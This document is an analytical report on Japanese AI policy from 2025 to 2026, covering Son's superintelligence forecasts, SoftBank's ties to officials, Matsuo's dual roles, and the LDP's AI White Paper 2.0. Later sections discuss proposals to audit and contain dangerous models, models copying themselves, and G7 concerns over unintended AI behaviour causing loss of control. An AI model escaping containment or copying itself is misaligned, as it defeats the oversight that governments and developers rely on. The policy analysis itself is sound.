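The Cabinet Office's July slides show how far away this is, at least for humanoid robots. They list nine humanoid models, five of them American, three Chinese and one Norwegian. Unitree, one of the Chinese makers, had a 2025 total of 5,500 units for its G-1 and aimed for 10,000 to 20,000 in 2026. Most of the machines run for two to five hours on a battery, which is less than a shift. But AI robots need not be humanoid, and Japanese companies have long experience of making industrial arms and their parts. The robot target also fits the labour shortage better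 than office software does, because the worst shortages are in manual work.

On 14 July, the day the cabinet adopted the plan, Son forecast that in 2040 investment worldwide would be almost $5 trillion a year and AI-related industries would make up about 20% of world GDP. The official productivity figure had come out three weeks earlier. At ¥150 to the dollar, the ¥101.6 trillion in the plan comes to about $45 billion a year, or less than 1% of Son's worldwide total. Japan produces nearly 4% of the world's output, so on this measure officials were planning for a much smaller AI build-up than Son described.

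### What 0.2 points a year adds up to

Suppose that Japan's economy would otherwise grow by 1% a year. If output is 100 in 2026, it reaches 114.9 in 2040. With growth of 1.2% it reaches 118.2, which is 2.8% higher. The starting growth rate makes almost no difference, because 0.2% compounded over 14 years is always about 3%:

1.002¹⁴ ≈ 1.028

This assumes that the faster growth begins at once and lasts. If the extra growth instead rose steadily from zero in 2026 to 0.2 percentage points in 2040, the gain would be about half as large. But higher productivity also makes investment more profitable. On the textbook assumption that a third of national income goes to the owners of capital, the extra investment would eventually bring the gain to a little over 4%.

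Son's 20% is the share of world output that he expects AI-related industries to produce, not a growth rate, so it can't be compared directly with this 3%. Suppose world output is 100 and those industries start from almost nothing.

- If AI companies take over work worth 20 from other companies, the others shrink to 80 and the total is still 100. Son's forecast comes true and the world is no richer.
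- If everything AI companies produce is additional, the others stay at 100 and AI companies produce 25, which is 20% of the new total of 125. Spread over 14 years, that is about 1.6 points of extra growth a year, or eight times the Japanese government's figure.

Japan could also get its 3% with hardly any AI industry. If hospitals and builders used cheap AI to treat more patients and finish more houses, the gain would count as healthcare and construction. Son's forecast also covers the whole world, while the government's covers only Japan. When a Japanese hospital pays an American developer for AI, the developer's output counts towards the American economy. Son could therefore be right about the world while Japan gains only the official 3%. This is one reason the government worries about Japan's "digital deficit", the amount by which the country's payments for foreign digital services exceed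 its earnings from selling such services abroad.

Officials' own, much more optimistic number is the 1.3% a year in the slides, which compounds to about 20% over 14 years. That happens to match Son's figure but measures output per hour of work. The 1.3% is larger than the 0.2 points partly because output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment, such as robots. It also covers all use of robots, self-driving vehicles and AI, whereas the 0.2 points are only what Japan would gain by adopting AI faster. Total output would rise by less than 20% if hours worked fell along with the population.

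The government's forecast of 0.2 points implies that Japan in 2040 will still be recognisably the country it is today. Companies will have adopted AI somewhat faster than they otherwise would have, making the economy a few per cent larger, and people will still be responsible for decisions. If a superintelligence arrived in 2028 and did most office work for less than a clerk's wage, that forecast would almost certainly be far too low.

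Son's 20% forecast would also look cautious. It would leave four-fifths of the world economy outside the AI industry twelve years after the arrival of a machine 10,000 times as intelligent as a person. Shortages of electricity, factories and robots could hold such a machine back for a long time, and so could laws that require a human decision. But a very successful ordinary technology could also reach 20%, so the figure alone would not suggest that Son expected superintelligence.

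## SoftBank's access to government

Son could put his views to officials directly. He took Sam Altman to see Ishiba in February 2025, and one of SoftBank Group's outside directors, Yutaka Matsuo, chaired the government's AI panels. SoftBank's companies also joined projects in Japan and the United States that Japan was helping to pay for. These contacts are public, but most of the conversations aren't, so the evidence for influence has to come from what each side announced, asked for and paid for.

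### Son and Altman's visit to Ishiba

On 3 February 2025, SoftBank and OpenAI held an event in Tokyo for Japanese business leaders. Son told them that their companies accounted for about half of Japan's GDP (SoftBank, 2025). He introduced Cristal intelligence while holding a blue crystal ball (Swift, 2025). The AI system would connect OpenAI's models to each customer's own records and software. AI agents could then write financial reports, draft documents and answer customers. SoftBank promised to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for its own companies (SoftBank Group, 2025).

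Son's forecast that large Japanese corporations would soon be the first to get AGI was part of the pitch. He later added that AGI would understand human emotions, Axios reported. His forecast of who would get AGI first closely matched his sales plan, under which SoftBank and OpenAI's joint venture would sell only to major companies in Japan, and SoftBank's own companies would get OpenAI's most advanced models before anyone else in the country.

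He compared companies with and without such agents to countries with and without electricity, and said the difference in productivity would be huge. Because Japan was short of workers, officials were already arguing that AI would raise productivity. Ishiba could have accepted the entire sales pitch without changing his own speeches on the economy.

Son and Altman went to the prime minister's office later that day. The official record, the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Meeting with Mr. SON Masayoshi and Mr. Sam Altman* (2025), is a single sentence with their names and titles. Kyodo News' *SoftBank, OpenAI agree to set up joint venture for AI services* (2025) reports that Son had come to tell Ishiba about the venture, shortly after the Chinese startup DeepSeek's chatbot drew worldwide attention. Ishiba promised measures "to strengthen collaboration between Japan and the United States"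 on AI. Altman told reporters afterwards that the venture would bring very advanced AI to the Japanese market. Neither man mentioned AGI in the remarks Kyodo quoted. Son had told the business audience that he hoped to extend the services to government, medicine and education, so Ishiba's government was also a possible customer.

A month later, on 3 March, Ishiba sent a video message to the countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process. He called AI the key to solving various social challenges and gave information manipulation and leaks of sensitive data as examples of its risks (Ishiba, 2025, *Video Message by Prime Minister ISHIBA*). Kishida had given disinformation as his example the year before. Officials tend to reuse the wording of earlier diplomatic messages, so the similarity is only mild evidence that the visit left Ishiba's view of AI unchanged.

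At the Tokyo event, Altman said that a useful agent needs access to a company's systems, code and knowledge, which takes a lot of customisation for each company. This looks more like later policy than Son's forecast does, since the government put a similar idea, vertical AI, at the centre of its second Basic Plan seventeen months later. But software firms were already adapting general models to their customers' data in early 2025, so officials could have come across the idea in many other places. The government also wanted to rely less on foreign suppliers, while Son and Altman were selling an American model.

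### Japanese money for projects in America

In December 2024 Son met Donald Trump, then president-elect, at Mar-a-Lago and pledged to invest $100 billion in the United States. No Japanese official had yet managed to get a meeting with Trump, according to Goto (2025), in *Tech Diplomacy and Trump*, and Son made clear that the Japanese government had played no part in arranging his. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that officials in Tokyo, who feared new tariffs, praised the pledge as a goodwill gesture.

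By May 2025 Son had a larger proposal, for a joint US-Japanese sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) that would start with about $300 billion. He had discussed it with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Fortune (2025). The Japan Times reported that the US Treasury and Japan's finance ministry would own and run the fund together. Capital Brief's *Softbank's Son mulls US-Japan sovereign wealth fund* relayed a report that the idea had come up at the highest political levels in both capitals.

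Two months later Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in American industries, and Trump set a 15% tariff on Japanese goods instead of the 25% he had threatened. If Son helped to shape any large measure, it was most likely this agreement, which came soon after his proposal. Both called for governments to direct enormous sums into American technology and infrastructure.

Tariffs explain the deal well enough without Son. Ryosei Akazawa, the minister who negotiated it, said the lower rate could save Japan about ¥10 trillion, according to Bisnow's *Japan To Fund $550B Investment Vehicle Benefiting U.S. Industrial*. Trump had also talked about an American sovereign wealth fund during his campaign, and after taking office he ordered two departments to plan one.

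The terms of the actual deal also differed from Son's proposal, under which each government would have held a significant stake. The US government chooses the projects and keeps 90% of the profits once Japan has recovered its investment, according to *Masayoshi Son Hammers Out High-Tech Factories Plan With White House*, a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report by Whelan, Brown and Dawsey.

Son therefore most needed to persuade American officials. He first pitched a $1 trillion industrial city in the Arizona desert to members of Trump's cabinet in the spring of 2025, and he described it to Trump that summer. By December the plan had become a network of factory parks on federal land, and money pledged by Japan would pay for the first phase. The Japanese government declined to comment.

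Takaichi and Trump held a signing ceremony for the investment agreement in Tokyo in October 2025, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Drives Forward Billions in Investments from Japan* (2025) listed possible projects. SoftBank Group was one of several companies listed for energy projects worth up to $332 billion, and was to help design, supply and maintain large power systems. Toshiba, Murata and Fujikura, three firms that Son approached about his factory parks, were listed for projects worth up to $60 billion in total. Whelan and colleagues noted that the list overlapped heavily with Son's plan. They did not say when he approached the three firms, so he may have done so because they were already on the list.

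The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced the first projects in February 2026. The largest was a $33.3 billion gas power plant in Ohio, about 6% of the pledge, and METI named SoftBank Group, Toshiba, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric as interested companies, according to DIGITIMES (2026). American and Japanese companies then formed the Portsmouth Consortium to win business at the site, which is meant to have 9.2 gigawatts of generating capacity as well as AI infrastructure. In the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Japan's participation a direct result of Trump's trade policies.

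The Ohio plant suited both Son, who wants electricity for AI, and the Japanese government, which wanted lower tariffs. Japan could agree to finance it without having an opinion about when superintelligence will arrive.

### Contacts under Takaichi

Official records of a prime minister's meetings can omit the names of some attendees. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2026) reports that Takaichi received Microsoft president Brad Smith "and others" on 3 April 2026. An AFP photo caption on Channels TV (2026) identifies two of the others as Junichi Miyakawa, chief executive of the mobile operator SoftBank Corp., and Kunihiro Tanaka, who runs the data-centre company Sakura Internet and sits on the government's expert AI panel. A search of official notices for SoftBank's name would miss this meeting and could also miss one with Son.

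SoftBank's competitors also had access. Takaichi met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on 29 October 2025, about a week after she took office (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Courtesy Call from Anthropic CEO Amodei*, 2025). If private conversations did change how officials talked about AI, the change may not have come from Son's alone.

At SoftBank's June 2026 shareholders' meeting, Son said the company was considering an investment in Tokyo Electric Power, Japan's largest utility, which would help SoftBank build AI data centres (Seo, 2026, *Son Masayoshi says there is no time to retire*). The state has controlled the utility since 2012, after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, so a large investment would probably need the government's consent.

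### Yutaka Matsuo's two roles

Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, is the most regular link between SoftBank Group and the government. *人工知能は人間を超えるか* (Matsuo, 2016) shows that he was advising ministries before he had any post at SoftBank. The later dates come mainly from his slides, *生成AIの動向と日本の展望* (Matsuo, 2024), and from SoftBank Group's *Biography* (2024) and *Appointment of Board Directors* (2026).

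| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| By 2016 | Member of panels for METI, the labour ministry, the communications ministry and the Cabinet Office |
| June 2019 | Joins SoftBank Group's board as an outside director |
| 2021 | Expert member of the prime minister's council on a "new form of capitalism" |
| 2023 | Chair of the AI Strategic Council |
| August 2024 | Chair of the study group whose report led to the AI Promotion Act |
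| 2025 | Chair of the expert panel on AI strategy |
| April 2026 | SoftBank Group nominates him for another term from 24 June |

Two prime ministers, Kishida and Takaichi, have worked with Matsuo since 2023. Both are on the Cabinet Office list for the AI Strategic Council's first meeting, when Takaichi was the science and technology minister. A third, Ishiba, attended a course on generative AI at the University of Tokyo with five of his ministers on 26 April 2025, according to the Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory's *Prime Minister Ishiba and Cabinet Ministers Attend Generative AI Intensive Course* (2025). The upper house had not yet voted on the AI bill, and the ministers included Minoru Kiuchi, who was responsible for it. Akazawa also attended, and was at METI by the time the ministry funded SoftBank's consortium in 2026.

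In *Message from External Board Director*, part of SoftBank Group's 2025 annual report, Matsuo (2025) described the company's spending on chips, power and OpenAI as part of a "quest to realize ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He called these ambitions "both compelling and inspiring" and wrote that Son regularly shared them with the outside directors. He gave no date for ASI and did not repeat Son's 10,000-times figure. He thought that realizing the vision would depend on how well the company's leaders carried it out.

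In the same message, Matsuo praised the AI Promotion Act, which the Diet had passed two months earlier. He thought the law's logic was sound because managing risks would help innovation. He gave misinformation as an example of a risk, and he wanted clear rules on privacy, security, transparency and accountability. Even when writing for SoftBank's shareholders about superintelligence, he described AI's dangers much as Ishiba had in March. He did not discuss people losing control of ASI, although his own study group had listed that danger for AGI.

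Matsuo is the obvious candidate for having brought Son's views to the government, if anyone did, but neither Son's dates nor superintelligence appears in the Act or the Basic Plans. Matsuo had also written about machines overtaking people before Son's 2017 forecast in Barcelona. In 2015 he published a book whose title means "Will artificial intelligence surpass humans?", and he used the same title for his 2016 slides.

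Officials also heard about extreme dangers at an April 2024 round table, where Matsuo joined the head of Japan's AISI and a METI official. *Japan SPOTLIGHT* (2024) published the discussion under a title meaning "Is AI humanity's enemy or friend?" The moderator opened by saying that some people compared generative AI to the atomic bomb and others thought it might even cause a war.

Matsuo's two roles raise a separate question about conflicts of interest: whether somebody with a duty to SoftBank should lead the discussion of policies that affect it. SoftBank Group classes him as an independent officer, a stock-exchange category for outside directors who are unlikely to have conflicts with ordinary shareholders. That classification protects shareholders but does not address conflicts with his government role. The Cabinet Office's list of expert panel members describes him only as a professor,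 although he discloses the directorship in his own slides. The list does show the employers of the panel members from Sony and NEC, who have comparable interests.

### Public money for SoftBank's computers and for Noetra

METI was helping to pay for SoftBank's AI computers before Son began to forecast AGI within ten years. It approved up to ¥5.3 billion for SoftBank Corp. in July 2023 and up to ¥42.1 billion more in May 2024, both under an economic security law, to secure Japan's supply of cloud computing. METI promised Sakura Internet, a much smaller company, up to ¥50.1 billion under the same scheme in April 2024. The funding evidently did not depend on a founder's forecasts of superintelligence, though Sakura's founder, Tanaka, sat on the AI Strategic Council at the time.

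A far larger sum followed on 30 June 2026, when METI chose Noetra, a company led by SoftBank Corp., Sony, NEC and Honda, to build a Japanese foundation model for robots. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* put the total at up to ¥1 trillion. Noetra is to receive ¥387.3 billion in fiscal 2026 and the rest over the following four years if the work progresses, according to Chen (2026), *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*.

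Noetra has 44 investors, many of them manufacturers, and the government's research institute AIST is a partner, so the funding is not a trillion-yen grant to SoftBank. But SoftBank has a strong position in Noetra. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, used to develop language models at SoftBank, and SoftBank Corp. could gain further if Noetra rented computers from it.

Noetra's model is supposed to help machines see and move, so the project is also separate from the work on self-improving models on which Son bases his forecasts. Son has a commercial interest in robots, and on 24 June 2026, six days before METI's decision, he announced plans to mass-produce them. Officials can't have taken the priority from that announcement, because the cabinet had already named physical AI as one of Japan's best chances in December 2025.

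### What SoftBank wanted and what the government was buying

Chen reported that the government funded Noetra because it wanted to depend less on American and Chinese AI and make Japanese manufacturers more competitive. Asia Times also cited national security, since officials worried about how fast the United States and China were advancing. AGI was not among the government's stated reasons. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) covered the model together with the government's robot target for 2040.

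SoftBank and its partners asked for the money in similar terms. According to theCUBE Research, they submitted a proposal on "Physical AI Foundation Technologies" to a robotics programme at NEDO, the state agency that funds industrial research. Tamba argued that sovereign AI would matter more as AI became central to business. Applicants usually write what a funding programme calls for, and a proposal about machines 10,000 times as intelligent as people would not have suited this one. SoftBank Corp. adopted the government's framing here, as it had in its safety report for the Hiroshima process.

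SoftBank's access may have influenced budgets without changing the government's language on AI. Officials knew the company well, and it could offer engineers, computers and industrial partners. They might have favoured it for those reasons while ignoring Son's forecasts. This is hard to establish because Japan has few companies that could lead such a project, so SoftBank Corp. might have won the same support without Son's meetings with prime ministers.

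Alternatively, officials may have accepted Son's urgency but described it in more respectable terms. "Superintelligence" would look strange in a budget request, where "sovereignty" and "competitiveness" are normal. The Next Web's *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* reported Tamba's description of the venture. METI's payments are also weighted towards the start, with 39% of the maximum in the first of five years, compared with 20% under an even split.

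But both have ordinary explanations. A developer has to buy or rent computers before it can train a model, so its costs come early. And Japan could feel that it was running out of time because American and Chinese companies were getting further ahead, even if none of them was close to superintelligence. Fear of falling behind was already the government's main argument for the AI Promotion Act.

The length of the project is better evidence of what officials expected. Son publicly predicted superintelligence by June 2028, early in the third year of Noetra's funding. Someone who believed him might still want Japanese robots, because even a superintelligence would need machines to do physical work. But they would find it harder to justify waiting until 2030 to pay the last instalments, or making them depend on steady progress with a model that a superintelligence could presumably improve very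 quickly. By October 2026, SoftBank Group had put about ten times as much money into OpenAI as the government had offered Noetra for all five years.

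## AGI and superintelligence in the ruling party and the Diet

Neither of the government's Basic Plans mentions AGI, but the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) does in its *AI White Paper 2.0*, finished in the spring of 2026. The paper opens with a remark about enormous change by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Later, the party asks the government to develop the Hiroshima AI Process "with an eye to the AGI era". Ministries don't have to follow party papers, but several of the LDP's earlier AI proposals became policy.

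### The earlier white papers

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP, 自由民主党) published its first AI white paper in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. In it the party called for a new strategy, a central command for AI policy and stronger support for developers. A year later the party described that paper as the Big Bang of AI in Japan.

The 2024 white paper set out one strategy for making Japan more competitive and another for ensuring safety. The safety chapter covered governance, disinformation, copyright and "further efforts" on AI safety. None of the chapter or section headings mentioned AGI. The communications ministry posted the paper on its website as a reference document, which is one way party ideas reach officials.

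By 2026 the LDP was claiming a good deal of credit for developments that followed its first three white papers, including the Hiroshima process and the AI Promotion Act. It traced the Act to a draft "Responsible AI Promotion Basic Act" by members of its working group. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for the bill, had instead credited the government's expert panel. Both accounts could be right, since the party first asked for a law and the experts then designed a lighter one.

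### An "AI-driven nation"

The party's AI subcommittee agreed on the 2026 paper on 23 April, and the Japanese original, 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), is dated 19 May. Son gave his two-year forecast on 1 June, so the paper could not have drawn on it.

The LDP proposed a new national goal of making Japan an "AI-driven nation" (*AI kudō-gata kokka*), which means redesigning industry, government and daily life on the assumption that AI is always present. The party cited the arrival of agentic AI as its reason, and pointed out that identity checks, legal liability, taxation and social security are all designed for a human who is applying for something or is responsible for it. If an AI agent orders goods or signs a contract, officials need to know whose act it was.

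The party compared AI agents to steam, electricity and the internet. It also wrote that intelligence was ceasing to be confined to individuals and was becoming infrastructure that all of society shares and consumes. This is a bigger claim than any in the Basic Plans, but it concerns how widely people use AI rather than how far AI exceeds them.

The LDP wanted Japan to ask what only humans can do, by which it meant the values for which people must take final responsibility, not simply what people are able to do. This part of its argument would hold up fairly well even if AI surpassed people at every task, because a country could still require people to take final responsibility, just as a minister answers for specialists who know far more than the minister does. The argument does assume that people could still overrule the machines.

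The party also wanted to be able to compare what different AI models maximise and which values they prioritise, so that Japan would have a choice. Researchers would call this an alignment question, but the LDP treated it as part of AI sovereignty, as if the main danger were that Japan might have to accept another country's values.

### Shane Legg's remark

On 17 March 2026, Legg and his colleague Shane Gu spoke to the subcommittee at a hearing on the arrival of the AGI era and Japan's possibilities. The party quoted one sentence from Legg: "This is only the beginning of an enormous transformation that will change human society."

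The English edition says Legg coined the term AGI, while the Japanese edition says, more accurately, that he sent it out into the world. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. Legg suggested it independently a few years later, and it caught on.

The quoted sentence gives no date, no definition of AGI and no specific danger. It comes straight after a description of AI agents, so the party was using a remark from a hearing about AGI to support its case for adopting agents. For more than a decade Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028, but the party did not print that date. If it had, a reader in June might easily have attributed it to Son, whose date for superintelligence is also 2028, although Legg was using it before Son's 2017 speech in Barcelona.

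The term AGI appears four times in the Japanese text: once to introduce Legg, twice in the proposal on the Hiroshima process, and once in the title of the March hearing. The term superintelligence does not appear.

### The people the party heard

An annex to the white paper lists 26 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. SoftBank, Son and OpenAI do not appear in the list or anywhere else in the text.

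The LDP heard from several other foreign companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke on 29 October 2025, the same day he met Takaichi. Palantir, an American data company, spoke about defence, Visa about payments, and TikTok about a video generator. Google and Google DeepMind sent five people to two sessions, more than any other company. These companies also sell AI or want something from Japanese regulators, so their advice was not disinterested. But the one person the party quoted on AGI works for a competitor of the company SoftBank has invested most in.

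The list includes a SoftBank Group director, Yutaka Matsuo, who spoke about national AI strategy on 25 February, three weeks before Legg. Like the Cabinet Office, the party identified him only as a professor. The annex gives topics, not transcripts, so Matsuo may have mentioned Son's forecasts, but if he did, the party did not use them.

The subcommittee also had a working group of seven outside experts. Four are lawyers, and the others are a former head of the Digital Agency's staff, a professor and a think tank researcher. None is listed as working for SoftBank.

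### The party's dates and its bet on vertical AI

The LDP gave no date for AGI, but it set dated targets for METI's robot foundation model project, which SoftBank's consortium Noetra later won. It wanted the project's model to match the top models as an AI agent by 2027, as measured by an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. By 2029, it wanted the project to lead to AI that can carry out tasks in the physical world, including specialist work.

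The 2027 target is hard to interpret because the top of the index keeps rising. Matching the best models of spring 2026 a year later would be difficult but imaginable, while matching those of 2027 would mean catching up with American developers who have far more money and computers. In the same paper, the party warned against reducing AI sovereignty to owning a Japanese general-purpose model.

The LDP was more open than the government's advisers about the risk of focusing on vertical (specialised) AI. One adviser quoted in the April discussion paper from the 内閣府 (Cabinet Office) had doubted that AGI was near. The LDP wrote that progress towards AGI was accelerating and that general-purpose models might eventually replace specialised ones. It concluded that Japan had to build its specialised systems quickly.

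Moving quickly only partly solves the problem, because a company that enters the market early will have only a few good years if a general model can soon do the same job for less. The party expected the Japanese market for vertical AI to reach about ¥3 trillion by 2030, but did not estimate how much of it would remain if a much better general model arrived.

### Population decline as an advantage

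The LDP mentioned labour shortages eight times, twice as often as AGI. It wanted AI to help with shortages of lorry drivers, care workers, builders, soldiers, and film and animation studio staff. So the party was interested in AGI but still wanted AI for the usual reason in Japan, which was to relieve labour shortages.

The Basic Plans present population decline as a problem that AI might relieve. In its white paper, the party also saw it as an opportunity, reasoning that Japan would gain the most from automation because its problems are so severe. The party hoped that Japan would solve these problems first and sell the solutions to countries that age later.

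The labour shortage could plausibly increase demand for AI. An employer who cannot find a driver has a stronger reason to buy a self-driving lorry than one who would have to dismiss somebody, and workers have less reason to object. But the shortage does not improve the technology, and judging by the party's own figures, Japanese organisations seem slow to adopt AI even when they need it. Fewer than one in ten firms with under 100 employees used it. Japan ranked 54th of 55 countries in an OECD comparison of AI use in schools, even though its schools are short of teachers.

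Self-driving systems could make up for Japan's shortage of drivers but leave it dependent on foreign companies. The LDP wrote that most Japanese systems still relied on hand-written rules and detailed maps, while foreign developers were training a single model to turn camera images into steering. It expected a system from Britain's Wayve to be in Japanese cars in fiscal 2027.

The white paper is blunter about office work than either Basic Plan. The party expected agents to take over simple, repetitive white-collar tasks, and cited OECD research finding that about 27% of jobs are in the occupations most exposed to automation. It noted evidence that young, inexperienced workers would lose more than older ones. It wanted public job centres to use AI to match displaced workers with new jobs, and asked ministries to advertise the attractions of essential work. Advertising seems a weak remedy when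 these jobs are hard to fill partly because they are badly paid, though the party also asked for retraining and a stronger safety net.

### Auditing and containing powerful models

The LDP connected only one policy directly to AGI, in its chapter on trust. The party asked the communications ministry to lead international talks about models powerful enough to threaten society. Governments would discuss timely audits of such models and how to contain them if they became a threat.

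"Containment" (*fūjikome*) is a strong word for a Japanese policy paper. The Hiroshima code asks developers to consider whether a model might copy itself, but leaves the response to them. The ruling party wanted governments to discuss their own response. It did not define a particularly powerful model or say who would have the authority to contain one, and it named no laboratory, scientist or foreign government as the source of the idea. Legg's hearing is an obvious possibility, since its title and the proposal both use the phrase "AGI era". Son is a less likely source, because he did not publicly call for governments to control the threat together until October.

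The LDP also wanted to change how Japan makes law. Officials usually start drafting after a serious accident shows the need for a law. The party wrote that AI was moving too fast for this and that the Diet should keep updating legislation in advance. The party asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that ignore requests under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, and to keep studying whether developers of especially important AI should report on their safety arrangements.

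Lawmakers who want to legislate before an accident need other evidence of danger. Forecasts are one option, but the party mostly turned to test results and information from developers. It wanted AISI to evaluate models and officials to read the safety documents that AI companies publish. The danger it described in most detail was cyberattacks by AI agents, for which it cited two disclosures about Anthropic's models. This approach would let Japan respond to a dangerous model without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

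### What reached the July plan

| Proposal in the white paper | Government position by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Give priority to vertical and physical AI | The second Basic Plan's two priorities |
| Seek "AI sovereignty" without making everything in Japan | Adopted in the plan under the same name |
| Present GENAI, the civil service's AI platform, as a model of AI sovereignty | The plan's working example |
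| Spread AI transformation (AX) to every organisation | Adopted, and in the plan's subtitle |
| Strengthen AISI, with Britain's institute as the benchmark | Staff to roughly double, with the same benchmark |
| Host an AI summit in fiscal 2028 | Host one as early as possible, with no date fixed |
| Discuss auditing and containing powerful models in the AGI era | Plan covers evaluation and governance of "high-performance AI" but does not mention AGI |

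The close match doesn't show that the party led and officials followed. Vertical AI, physical AI and AI sovereignty were already in the April discussion paper, and officials had been briefing the party throughout. In November 2025 the Cabinet Office briefed the subcommittee on Japanese and foreign safety institutes, and three weeks later the subcommittee considered an urgent proposal to strengthen AISI. The British benchmark may therefore have passed from officials to politicians and then back to officials.

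Officials kept most of the party's programme but not its AGI language. The Cabinet Office's AI policy office (AI政策推進室, 2026) still began its case for AI with Japan's economic problems in lecture slides dated 15 July, the day after the cabinet adopted the plan. One likely reason for leaving out AGI is that the plan's main measures did not depend on it. A cabinet decision also needs every minister's agreement, and a minister can easily object to a word that experts define differently.

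Press coverage could make the party's plans look larger or more official than they were. Asia Business Daily previewed the proposals in April under the headline *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*, but the party was asking the government to spend that money, specifically on AI for scientific research. The proposed spending is separate from the up to ¥1 trillion that METI later offered Noetra.

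### A minister's warning and the Diet

A cabinet minister raised the loss of human control before the party did. At the first meeting of the AI Strategic Headquarters, on 12 September 2025, the communications minister, Seiichiro Murakami, said that AI was advancing extremely fast. He added that people had pointed to foreign militaries' use of AI and to the problem of humans losing control of it, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. He wanted specialists to study other countries' strategies in depth before the government wrote its first plan.

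Murakami did not say who had pointed these problems out. His warning had little visible effect. He left office with Ishiba the following month, and the December plan did not list loss of control as a risk.

Murakami was speaking to other ministers. An answer in the Diet would have carried more weight, because legislators can hold a minister to it. The National Diet Library publishes searchable transcripts of debates in both houses. Anyone counting mentions of "AGI" in them as evidence of government policy would need to sort the mentions by speaker, because an opposition member's question or an invited professor's testimony does not commit the government.

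The bills that the LDP said were before the Diet in spring 2026 dealt with more immediate matters. One would make it easier for companies to develop AI with government-held data. Another would revise the personal information law, which the party hoped would give developers more private data. The committees' resolutions on the AI Promotion Act a year earlier had not mentioned AGI either.

The Diet member with the most direct professional knowledge of AI is probably Takahiro Anno, an engineer and science-fiction writer who studied in Matsuo's laboratory. He founded a small party, Team Mirai ("Team Future"), in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house that July. Anno and his party describe AI as a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. People had been making that comparison for years, and Anno, as an AI engineer, would not have needed to get it from Son.

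The comparison with the Industrial Revolution also differs from Son's forecast. The Industrial Revolution took generations, and people kept designing the machines. Governments had to deal with workers who lost their trades, new kinds of accident and cities that grew too fast. A politician who expects something similar from AI will think about retraining, taxes and schools, much as the LDP did. Son, by contrast, expects each model to design a better one until no human engineer can keep up.

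## Security risk and the change in official language in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Japan's AI law had no penalties, and the government's AI plan did not list loss of control as a risk. By the end of November, the government had outlined a bill to penalise providers of powerful models who defy the government over safety, and Takaichi had told other governments that loss of control was a security challenge. The reasons officials gave for the bill's requirements are important for judging Son's influence.

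### Claude Mythos and the June draft

By 20 June the government had released a draft of the second Basic Plan, in which officials warned of a growing risk of cyberattacks that use AI. Jiji Press reported that the officials had advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. They proposed working with foreign government agencies and AI developers on such risks.

The news agency made the link to Mythos; the Cabinet Office names no model in the governance section of its July plan. There it writes that autonomous attacks are already a real threat because AI is finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never allowed. A model that finds such mistakes quickly helps both attackers and defenders, but an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while defenders have to repair every copy of the software.

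Under a package called Project YATA-Shield, the government planned to warn operators of critical infrastructure, starting with fields such as finance, and to use high-performance AI to check its own important systems for flaws. AISI would gather information on models' hacking ability and test the models. The Cabinet Secretariat, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, leads this work with eleven other bodies, including the police, the financial regulator and the defence ministry.

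So officials saw the same models as both a threat and part of the defence. A government that wants to use such a model to protect its own computers is unlikely to want it banned.

### Takaichi's promise to review the Act

On 10 July Takaichi told the AI Strategic Headquarters that high-performance AI would help solve Japan's problems and strengthen the country, but that it also raised fears of new risks such as misuse in cyberattacks. According to the Prime Minister's Office text, she said the government would strengthen AISI and review the AI Promotion Act and related systems so that it could evaluate high-performance AI.

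This was a narrow purpose. A safety institute can test a model that is on sale, as any customer can, but it needs the developer's help to test one before release or without its usual safeguards. Under the Act, officials could not penalise a developer for refusing.

Takaichi spent more of the speech on investment. She assigned named ministers to promote vertical and physical AI and to arrange an AI summit, but did not name anyone to review the Act. The fields she wanted to invest in included defence and cyber security as well as those where AI could relieve labour shortages, so security was now a reason for wanting AI alongside the older ones.

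The older reasons were still prominent in the autumn. On 1 October Takaichi said that using high-performance AI was indispensable to Japan's growth strategy, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). Because the term "high-performance AI" can also appear in arguments for growth, counting its uses would overstate official alarm.

On 26 October the government's expert panel looked at a 2025 survey of about 96,000 workers. Only 8.9% of those in medicine and care, and 17.7% of those in construction, said their workplace was using or trying out generative AI, compared with 46.8% in information and communications. Officials asked whether the government should write a short-term plan by the end of the year for industries with severe labour shortages. They also presented the working group that would revise the Act.

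### "Loss of control" in October and November

The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, with France in the chair, to discuss the security of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the chair's statement covers two groups of risks. The first is cyber security problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second is misuse by people who want to attack computers or develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

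The ministers discussed what providers could do about these risks at every stage of development, including before release. They also considered creating a dedicated high-level group, because the G7 currently divides the subject among four channels for digital policy, cyber security, finance and foreign affairs, but they did not decide to create one. A chair's statement summarizes a discussion, so it commits the members to less than the voluntary Hiroshima code does.

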